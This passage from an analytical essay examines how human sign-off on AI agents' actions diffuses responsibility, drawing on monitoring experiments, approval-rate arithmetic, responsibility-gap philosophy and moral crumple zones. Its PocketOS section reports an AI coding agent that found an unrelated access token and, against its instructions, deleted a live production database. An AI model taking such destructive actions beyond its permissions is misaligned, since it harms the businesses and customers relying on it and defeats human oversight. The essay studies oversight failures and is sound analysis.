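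A second approver may not add safety the way extra bystanders do at a street fight. Bystanders can all see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in, but a payment to a fraudster looks like any other payment, and a manager seldom knows how carefully a colleague checked it. In that respect approvers are more like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who could not observe each other.

### Two people checking one machine

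Unlike the students, who knew that something was wrong, an approver has to discover the problem. Experiments on monitoring are closer to that task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three jobs modelled on those in a chemical plant's control room. One job was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process, which some participants did alone and others did with a second monitor. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two follow-up experiments, which also tested whether feedback on individual performance would help.

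In this research, people who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the process checked it less often than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The difference shrank when they expected someone to track their individual performance and report it to them afterwards.

Companies could copy that remedy, but besides keeping an approval log, they would have to find out which harmful actions each manager approved. They could, for instance, plant false payments or trace real losses to the managers who approved the actions that caused them.

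The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people searched images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot.

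Like the inspectors working alone, those who checked boards after a robot searched almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues infer that they still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a record that a manager opened a bill and spent three minutes on it doesn't prove that the manager reviewed it carefully.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. The robot had marked nearly all the defects, and people miss a larger share of rare items even when they work alone. A manager who reviews requests that software has already filtered faces both problems, because the filter makes bad requests rarer by removing most of them and gives the manager a reason to think the checking is done.

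A checker's effort also depends on how well their partner performs. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier studies in which people did not reduce their effort when their partner was only moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder when the partner did badly. Managers are therefore most likely to relax when an agent, or the software that screens its requests, is nearly always right.

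Distance may add to this. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed through group software. Diffusion of responsibility helped explain why members of larger and more scattered teams put in less effort. Approvers in different offices who share only a screen of requests work in similar conditions, though checking invoices is a very different task from brainstorming.

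### What a second or third signature adds

Suppose each approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's approval study did, and a refusal by any approver stops the action. If the approvers' misses are independent, Darley and Latané's formula gives a combined catch rate of 25.4% for two approvers (1 − 0.864²) and 35.5% for three. If they all miss the same actions, the rate stays at 13.6% however many people sign.

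Real cases will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that half of the harmful actions look normal on the approval screen, so nobody can catch them there, and that each approver catches 27.2% of the other half. Each approver still catches 13.6% of all harmful actions.

| Approvers per action | Caught if misses are unrelated | Caught if half of the harmful actions look normal on screen | Caught if everyone misses the same things |
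|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 23.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 30.7% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

In the middle case, the catch rate cannot exceed 50%, because extra approvers see the same information on the screen. Phoning the supplier would raise the catch rate more than adding seven approvers.

Anthropic's automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused six. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Two managers with the same training and the same screen probably have more misses in common than a person and a program do.

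The calculation so far also assumes that adding approvers doesn't reduce the time each has per action. If all three managers have to approve every action, each has 3.6 seconds per action instead of 10.8. Three approvers do no better than one if their individual catch rates fall from 13.6% to 4.8%. The lower rate is close to the 5% that Anthropic measured in people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

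In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, asked whether posting more guards would make nuclear sites more secure, and described several ways it could backfire. One cause can disable both the main safeguard and its backup. Guards may shirk because they count on other guards. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks, much as a company that requires two signatures might let its AI agents make larger payments. Sagan argued that engineers' calculations treat safeguards as independent, but people who know about one another are not. Sagan did not oppose backups in general.

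Managers could also have a rational reason to check less. On the earlier figures for £40,000 frauds, a £3 check saves £80 on average, but it saves money only when the colleague would have missed the fraud. A manager who believes the colleague catches 99% of frauds expects to save just 80p, which is less than the check costs, and so should skip it. If both managers believe this about each other, both beliefs are false because neither manager checks.

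*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related result for people who verify AI work. In its model, workers weigh the effort of checking against their personal gain, and some cut back on oversight even though they have no psychological bias. Small differences in how well people can verify the work lead to sharply different behaviour. Most of the experiments on partners can't separate this calculation from a weaker feeling of responsibility. The distinction affects the remedy, because a manager who has calculated wrongly needs to know how often their colleague actually catches errors, while one who feels less responsible may need to hear that they alone are responsible for this payment.

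### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS radar plane with a crew of 19 was controlling the airspace. The crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier that morning, but none of them warned the fighters.

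Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). One AWACS controller was supposed to handle aircraft on their way to the zone, and another was supposed to handle aircraft inside it. But helicopters often stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after entering the zone, as they did that day, while the fighters used the second controller's frequency. Each controller could therefore regard the helicopters as the other's responsibility. More senior officers on the plane could also have stepped in, but they had the controllers to rely on.

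The fighter pilots had their own double check. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, identified them as Iraqi and asked the other pilot to confirm. The other pilot answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the other pilot later explained that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. A second approver's click can be just as ambiguous, since it might mean "I have checked this and agree" or only "I have seen that you approved it".

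Snook gives diffusion of responsibility as one part of the explanation. Another is what he calls practical drift, in which people slowly move away from written procedures because local shortcuts work well enough on ordinary days. Drift can turn a division of labour into diffusion of responsibility without anyone deciding on it. For example, a finance department may require one manager to verify new bank accounts. If that manager starts trusting the others to mention anything odd, nobody verifies the accounts, even though the rule still exists.

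The accident shows that 19 people with relevant duties and equipment can provide less protection than their number suggests, but a single accident can't prove that the cause was psychological. The controllers may have failed to warn the fighters because they had lost track of the helicopters. The Air Force court-martialled one member of the crew, who was acquitted.

### When the work comes from an "AI employee"

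A manager might share responsibility with the agent, especially if the company presents the agent as a colleague. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on its organisation or work charts.

Wiles and colleagues then ran an experiment, with 813 managers in the final sample. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers received budget documents, and human resources managers received job descriptions. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the stated source differed. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to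 them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

On average, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers found about 41% of the errors whether they believed a tool or an AI employee had written the documents. They were also about equally likely to ask for another review.

The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart. In this group, calling the source an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the average score for checking by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The score, called F1, combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were right. For example, if the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the manager has found 35% of the errors, is right 70% of the time and scores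 0.47.

Managers with agents on their charts were also more likely to ask for help when the documents carried the "AI employee" label. Half asked when they thought a tool had written the documents, and the share was 22 percentage points higher with the label. Nearly all managers in the study wanted a second reviewer when there was no penalty for asking, so Wiles and colleagues gave managers tickets for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and took tickets away if they had found more.

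The managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their company's leaders and the AI system. In the same group, those reviewing a tool's work gave themselves 51 points and the AI system 19, on average. Those reviewing an AI employee's work gave themselves about nine fewer and the system about eight more. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the company wouldn't give the AI a bad performance review, but also that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". If other managers agree, they are assigning accountability to a system that can't explain its mistakes to a board or be penalized for them.

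The label "employee" alone doesn't explain the pattern, because managers showed no similar decline when they reviewed work credited to the human Alex. They gave their team about 12 more points for Alex's work than for a tool's, but kept roughly the same share for themselves. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an "AI employee" neither as a tool whose output is their own work nor as a subordinate they have to supervise.

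Reports of the experiment give different figures. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes the July 2026 version, which keeps the 16%. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reported in May that managers identified 18% fewer errors. They may have counted errors found instead of using the F1 score, since the share of errors found fell slightly more than the F1 score did. Leaving out the null result is a larger problem. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, presents the 18% as a finding about people in general, although three-quarters of the managers surveyed came from companies where Wiles and colleagues found little or no effect.

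The subgroup results also call for caution. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each label. The difference between them and other managers was significant at the 5% level for checking and for requests for help, but not for accountability. The experiment assigned the labels at random, but not whether managers had agents on their charts. Companies with agents on their charts tended to be larger, and their managers in the survey were less senior. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI explained the results and found that none did, but they report no such test for seniority. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention a comparison by organisation chart, though the full analysis plan is not public.

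The labels also came with different histories. Finance managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using it, while those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Six months without trouble is a reason to trust an assistant, whatever its title. Length of service can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months, but managers may interpret it differently for software than for a person.

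The extra requests for help are hard to interpret. In HCAMag, Wiles describes these managers as "kicking it down the road" because they already feel that the checking is not their job. But they had found fewer than a third of the errors on average, and under the rules of the experiment most of them should have asked for help. Their requests matched their performance better than those of managers who saw the "tool" label. At work, the value of such a request depends on the next reviewer. It is sensible to pass a payment to someone who knows the supplier, but the problem of the second signature returns if the next reviewer assumes that the first manager has read it.

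### When there is only one approver

A sole approver's responsibility can't diffuse among people, because there is no colleague to rely on. It might still pass to the agent, as it seems to have done for some of the managers with agents on their charts. The inspectors in the circuit-board experiment also had no human partner, and they found fewer defects when a robot had checked the boards first. PsyPost reports on University of East Anglia research into the "sense of agency", the feeling of having caused something oneself. Earlier studies had shown that this feeling weakens when other people could also act, and the new research found a similar effect with virtual agents.

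People who pass part of the responsibility to an agent may also let it do things that they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the numbers they reported from rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Among those who left the reporting to an AI system and gave it only a general goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12% to 16% were honest. When participants had to write explicit rules for the system, about three-quarters were honest.

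In the study by Köbis and colleagues, setting a vague goal let people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. A manager who tells an agent to "cut overdue payments by 20%" is in a similar position if the agent then changes the due dates. The people in the study gave instructions, which is different from approving a request that an agent has written, so the result applies most directly to managers who approve goals or broad rules in advance and never see the individual actions.

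Responsibility might instead pass to the company that built the agent. A manager could reason that the developer tested the agent and the employer chose to buy it, so it must not make serious mistakes. HCAMag describes a similar belief about employers, that a company wouldn't assign its managers a bad AI employee. There is much less evidence about developers. The managers who divided 100 points of accountability could assign some to "the AI system", but not to its developer separately. Some may have had the developer in mind when they blamed the system, but the results don't show how many.

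A manager could also feel less responsible because the responsibility is spread over so many small acts. Each of the three managers approves 2,000 actions a day, or 440,000 in a year of 220 working days. About 880 of those are harmful, and a manager who catches 13.6% of them lets through about 760. Yet no single approval seems to matter much, because 499 out of 500 are harmless and there are always more actions to review.

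This is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it. Darley and Latané's students faced one emergency, and the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues reviewed five documents at most. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, but tiredness and habit would produce the same decline in people who still felt fully responsible. A better test would give two groups the same requests at the same pace, but tell one group that these were its only approvals for the year and the other that they were a tiny part of its work for the year. If the second group caught fewer dangerous requests, tiredness couldn't explain the difference.

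## The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap

Suppose one of the day's 12 harmful actions is a message to a supplier, cancelling an order that an agent mistook for a duplicate. A manager approves the message after ten seconds because it reads like the dozens of correct cancellations that agents send every week. The parts never arrive, the factory closes for two days, and forty temporary workers lose two days' pay. There is no fraudster to blame this time, and the workers ask who is responsible.

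People who ask who is responsible for a harm might be told "nobody in particular" for either of two reasons. In the problem of many hands, so many people contributed to the harm that it is hard to find any one of them responsible, although some of them may be. In a responsibility gap, somebody should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for it. Better records can help with the problem of many hands because they may reveal who decided what, but they can't close a responsibility gap because there is no responsible person to identify.

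### Many small contributions

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for decisions they knew nothing about. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who fought a policy like the one who designed it. He wanted to judge officials by what they had personally done and what excuses they had.

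In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software, which teams write in pieces and assemble from other people's code. She added three more obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim to own software while disclaiming liability for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites this work in warning that responsibility for autonomous agents could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

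With AI agents, even a single action can have many sources, and the people behind them may never have met. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the standing instructions in the system prompt, the user's request, the text the model generates, and what tools and other agents return.

An inquiry might trace the cancelled order to four people. A purchasing clerk gave two orders nearly identical reference numbers. An engineer designed an approval screen that didn't show the other order. The finance director gave three managers the work of fifty, and one of the three clicked "approve". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By this test, all four people probably helped cause the closure, and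 so did whoever built the agent. Causing a harm is therefore not enough for blame. The clerk couldn't have guessed what a confusing reference number would lead to, but the director could have calculated that the managers didn't have enough time.

The case is harder when forty people each make a small, reasonable decision and the decisions combine badly. Even with perfect records, an inquiry would find contributors but nobody at fault. Committees and governments had this problem of many hands long before AI. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes it from the responsibility gap, which he defines as arising only when nobody is responsible because a system acted autonomously.

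### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias says that responsibility for an ordinary machine is divided according to its operating manual. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This division fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business.

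Applied to the cancelled order, the argument runs as follows.

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. No manager had control over the cancellation or could foresee the harm.
3. The agent cannot be held responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because the argument has ruled out only the managers and the agent. It also has to rule out the director, the engineers, the agent's developer and the company.

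In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places that have no such expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Companies that require sign-off on AI agents' actions have adopted this remedy anyway, often without experts to do the checking.

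### Carelessness and earlier choices

People can be responsible for a harm they didn't foresee if they should have foreseen it. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could neither control the vehicle nor predict its behaviour, but is still to blame for negligence. Someone who knew the risk was high and went ahead would be reckless, which is worse.

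The finance director is in much the same position as the engineer. The director could have learned from a sample of past actions that about one in 500 is harmful, and should have known that the managers couldn't check every action, even though nobody could have known that an agent would cancel this particular order. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no mistakes. That dismissal seems too quick, because an airline that stops inspecting its engines is to blame when a plane crashes, even if it couldn't have predicted which flight would crash.

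Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding a person responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but could have chosen not to drink before driving. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives a contrasting example of a driver whose wheel comes off. This driver is blameless, at least if they drive responsibly, have the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the accident.

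The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects to tracing because the earlier choice often looked harmless when the person made it. A manager who agreed to supervise one agent in January may have had no idea that there would be hundreds by June. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that people need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular event. If they are right, tracing assigns responsibility to the director who set the workload, and perhaps to a manager who kept approving actions after the numbers became unmanageable, but still not to the clerk.

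### Knowingly accepting an impossible workload

The manager who approved the cancellation can truthfully say they didn't know. Whether that is a good excuse depends on why they didn't know.

In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith called the failure to read it a "benighting act", meaning an earlier failure that keeps a person ignorant and leads to a later mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal. A colleague who skipped the same issue but happened to have no such patient was just as careless.

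For the manager, the benighting act would be agreeing to approve 2,000 actions a day while knowing there is time to check only 120 properly. The manager has in effect agreed to know almost nothing about the other 1,880. As with the doctor, it is debatable whether this makes the manager responsible for the factory closure or only for accepting the arrangement. The manager's conduct is harder to defend if colleagues believe that each signature certifies a check, because the manager is then misleading them 1,880 times a day.

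Pressure from superiors can reduce a manager's responsibility without removing it. A manager who volunteered for the job and concealed that nobody was reading the requests has little excuse. Another might have warned the director in writing that 120 checks a day was the limit, and been instructed to carry on. The director then has the knowledge that, according to the argument for a responsibility gap, nobody had. The manager can still check the riskiest requests first and mark the rest "approved unread". A manager who does all this and needs the job has a good excuse for a lost order. If the agents were setting drug doses, the excuse would be poor, because the manager should refuse to sign even at the risk of dismissal.

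The director can't avoid responsibility by saying that checking was the managers' duty. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Managers can't carefully review 2,000 actions a day, and trying to would conflict with any instruction to keep the agents from waiting.

A signature might also create a responsibility that the signer didn't otherwise have. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm by an AI system just by saying so, as they can give consent. Kiener argues that they can make themselves answerable for the harm, but rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. On this view, a manager's signature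 can oblige the manager to answer the workers' questions without making the manager guilty of anything. If the manager signed after a ten-second look, an honest answer would be mostly about the workload, and the workers would then have to question the director.

### Can the company itself be responsible?

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, argue that an organisation can be a responsible agent in its own right. To qualify, it must face morally significant choices, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgement. They base their argument on the fact that a group's decisions can differ from those of its members, though they don't think a company has a mind separate from its staff.

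Suppose the company had asked all three managers to vote on cancelling the order. Its policy is to cancel an order only if it is a duplicate and the supplier charges no fee.

| | Is it a duplicate? | Is cancelling free? | Should the company cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company takes a vote on each question and applies its policy to the results, it cancels the order, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. The workers could blame manager A for being wrong about the duplicate. But B and C each contributed to the decision too, by getting one question wrong, and both can say they opposed it.

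*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. A decision procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, only if a single person dictates the result. Companies with one approver per action seem to meet this condition, but a manager who approves whatever arrives determines very little of the result, unlike the dictator in the theorem.

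List and Pettit discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts convicted nobody of manslaughter. The blame that individuals fairly deserve in such a case adds up to much less than the harm seems to call for. Holding the company responsible as well makes up the difference and gives its members a reason to change how it works.

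One objection to holding a company responsible is that it feels no guilt, and that shareholders, customers and staff who did nothing wrong will bear the cost of any penalty. Individuals can also hide behind the company's responsibility, as Thompson feared. List and Pettit answer this second objection by holding both the company and the individuals responsible. Porter and colleagues take the weaker view that a company's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its human members. Even on this view, the forty workers can approach the company, which chose to use agents, set the number of managers and can pay the lost wages.

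According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, a 2022 article by the philosopher John Danaher, List has since suggested treating some AI systems like group agents, with a form of responsibility of their own. Porter and colleagues follow the majority in rejecting this, arguing that an AI system can't choose to act otherwise. A simpler, practical obstacle for the workers is that the agent has no money to compensate them.

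### Those who deny the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides views on the responsibility gap into three groups. Fatalists such as Matthias think the gap can't be closed, deflationists think it isn't a real problem, and those in between propose new kinds of responsibility to fill it.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that the gap exists. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents the argument, either responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to people, who can then answer for it, or it can't, in which case there is no fitting target of blame and demanding one is a mistake. Nobody speaks of a responsibility gap after a lightning strike, for example.

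The workers' demand differs from a demand to punish lightning because the company chose to give an agent a decision that a clerk used to make, and a clerk who carelessly cancelled the order would have been at fault. Johannes Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a responsibility gap, which exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human one imagines. A clerk confused by two nearly identical reference numbers might have been blameless too.

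Königs leaves open the possibility of responsibility gaps, but asks those who believe in them to specify when they arise. An agent's autonomy doesn't excuse people who were negligent, reckless or malicious. A gap therefore arises only if everybody took due care and the agent's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible.

The hypothetical company fails this test, since assigning three managers to 6,000 actions is not due care. A careful version of it might pass. Suppose it has fifty managers who spend three minutes on each request, a screen that shows both orders, and thoroughly tested agents. An agent then invents a plausible reason for the cancellation that even a careful manager can't tell is false. Nobody was careless, yet a clerk who made up the same reason would have been to blame. This looks like a real responsibility gap, though a much smaller one than the original argument implied.

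Königs thinks that even genuine responsibility gaps needn't worry us much. The main fear is that people will stop taking care if nobody can blame them, but anyone who is careless can still be blamed. Compensation is a separate matter, because it may be fair to make a company pay for damage even if nobody deserves blame.

This reply depends on people knowing what due care is. For driving or surgery, long experience has produced rough standards. Companies that use AI agents are still setting theirs, and if most of them assign 6,000 approvals to three managers, that may come to look normal. A director could then meet the industry standard while leaving nearly everything unchecked.

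Blame and compensation also don't cover everything people want from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, in blame for wrongdoing, the ability to explain one's conduct to others, the public accountability of officials, and people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. The company could dismiss the director and pay the forty workers without being able to explain why the agent cancelled their order.

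### Accountability sinks and agency laundering

Even when somebody is responsible, the people harmed may be unable to reach them. Dan Davies, a writer and former bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that cuts the link between the people a decision affects and anyone who could change it. In one of his examples, staff of the airline KLM put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, the airline was following government policy, and the officials behind the policy had not had this case in mind.

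Responsibility for the cancelled order could disappear in the same way. The workers complain to a supervisor, who says the finance department approved the message. The finance manager says it met the approval rules. Those rules came from a project team that no longer exists. They may all be telling the truth, and no one designed the arrangement to frustrate complaints.

In agency laundering, by contrast, somebody does have a part to hide. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term for obscuring one's own moral responsibility by having a technology or process act, and letting it keep others from demanding an account. The finance director would be doing this by telling the workers that "the AI made an error, and a manager signed off on it". Both statements are true, but they steer attention away from the director's decision about staffing. (They also put the manager in line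 for the blame.)

Responsibility laundering is possible only when somebody is responsible, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is, though the two can look the same to the workers. A company that claims there was a responsibility gap after an accident has an interest in being believed, so the claim deserves checking against the company's decisions about workload, access and testing.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

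On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Crane gave the founder's account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it had trouble with a login. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

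To do so, it needed a token, a digital key that lets software send commands to another company's systems. The agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway then recovered the data within half an hour of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane.

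Crane had approved a setup with a leading model, written safety rules, and a product advertised as protecting against destructive commands, but nobody had signed off on the deletion itself. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. Several parties could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless.

| Party | What it could have done | What it knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token out of the agent's reach, and kept a recent backup with another company | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says nothing warned him that a token for web domains could delete data |
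| Cursor | Blocked the agent from using keys found in unrelated files, or from deleting data without approval | Crane says a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in one of its safeguards in December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step | No model follows written rules every time |
| Railway | Delayed deletions, and made narrow tokens the obvious choice | Its website already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours |

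Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The narrower tokens he describes limit which project or environment a holder can reach. He mentions limits on kinds of action only for third-party apps that a user has authorised. So even a narrower token, created to manage the live system's domains, might have been able to delete the system's data.

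Under Porter and colleagues' test, all four parties helped cause the loss. This is a problem of many hands, but the evidence for a responsibility gap is weak. Railway had clearly foreseen that people would delete volumes by mistake, because it gave customers who deleted one on its website two days to change their minds. Abdelwahab had described the software behind that delay in a post online by February 2026. The delay didn't apply to commands that other software sent directly. When Railway extended it to those commands, *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) said that the change would protect against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". An ordinary faulty script could have done the same damage, so the agent's autonomy doesn't explain why the data had so little protection.

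The agent's autonomy matters more for its makers' share of the responsibility. The agent decided to look for a key and delete a volume, against its instructions. Cursor and Anthropic couldn't have predicted that particular step, but they could have predicted that an agent able to run commands would sometimes run a destructive one. How far either company was negligent depends on what testing it had done and what safeguards were practical, and Crane's account isn't enough to establish that. Leib asked both companies for comment and reported no reply.

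When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of the rules it had broken. Text that a model generates afterwards isn't reliable evidence of what led to the action, though many readers took the list as a confession. Crane also had no way to impose consequences on the agent. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which alone would come close to agency laundering, but in the same statement Cooper said that Railway's older deletion command had lacked the delay and that the company had fixed it. In the post, Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and said less about why PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere.

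The rental firms' customers were furthest from anyone who could help. They could complain at the counter to staff who had never heard of Railway. The firms could complain to PocketOS, which had to ask Railway about the data and Cursor about the agent. The chain worked better than most accountability sinks, partly because Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, and a founder with fewer readers might have waited longer for an answer.

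Crane wants vendors to require confirmation that an agent can't supply itself, such as a text message to a person. This would have added the missing sign-off, but it might not have saved the database. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in the test copy and the live system. A request that showed only the name would therefore have looked like a harmless request to delete test data. The 48-hour delay doesn't depend on anybody spotting the mistake in advance. Crane started getting messages about failing systems almost at once, and with the delay would have had nearly two days to cancel the deletion.

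## The moral crumple zone

People looking for someone to blame can pick the wrong person. After a loss at the invented company, the log has a manager's name beside the harmful action but no record that the manager had only ten seconds to look at it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that less of the force reaches the people inside. The analogy is deliberately inexact, because here the person absorbs the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

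In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a failure still gets much of the blame, whether from the press, an employer or a court. This spares somebody or something else, such as the system, its designers or the managers who decided how to use it. In agency laundering, somebody obscures their own part in a decision, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, simply because the person at the controls is the easiest one to see. It also differs from an accountability sink, where victims have nobody to reach, because they can reach a person, though one who couldn't have done much about the problem.

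### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's main examples are a nuclear accident and a plane crash. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

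Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and the design of its control room, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe the workers were trying to clear. They had also told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

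Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the sensors that measure its airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back each time a pilot lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

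Elish argues that the rules for autopilots help produce this kind of blame. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight, however much of it the computer flies.

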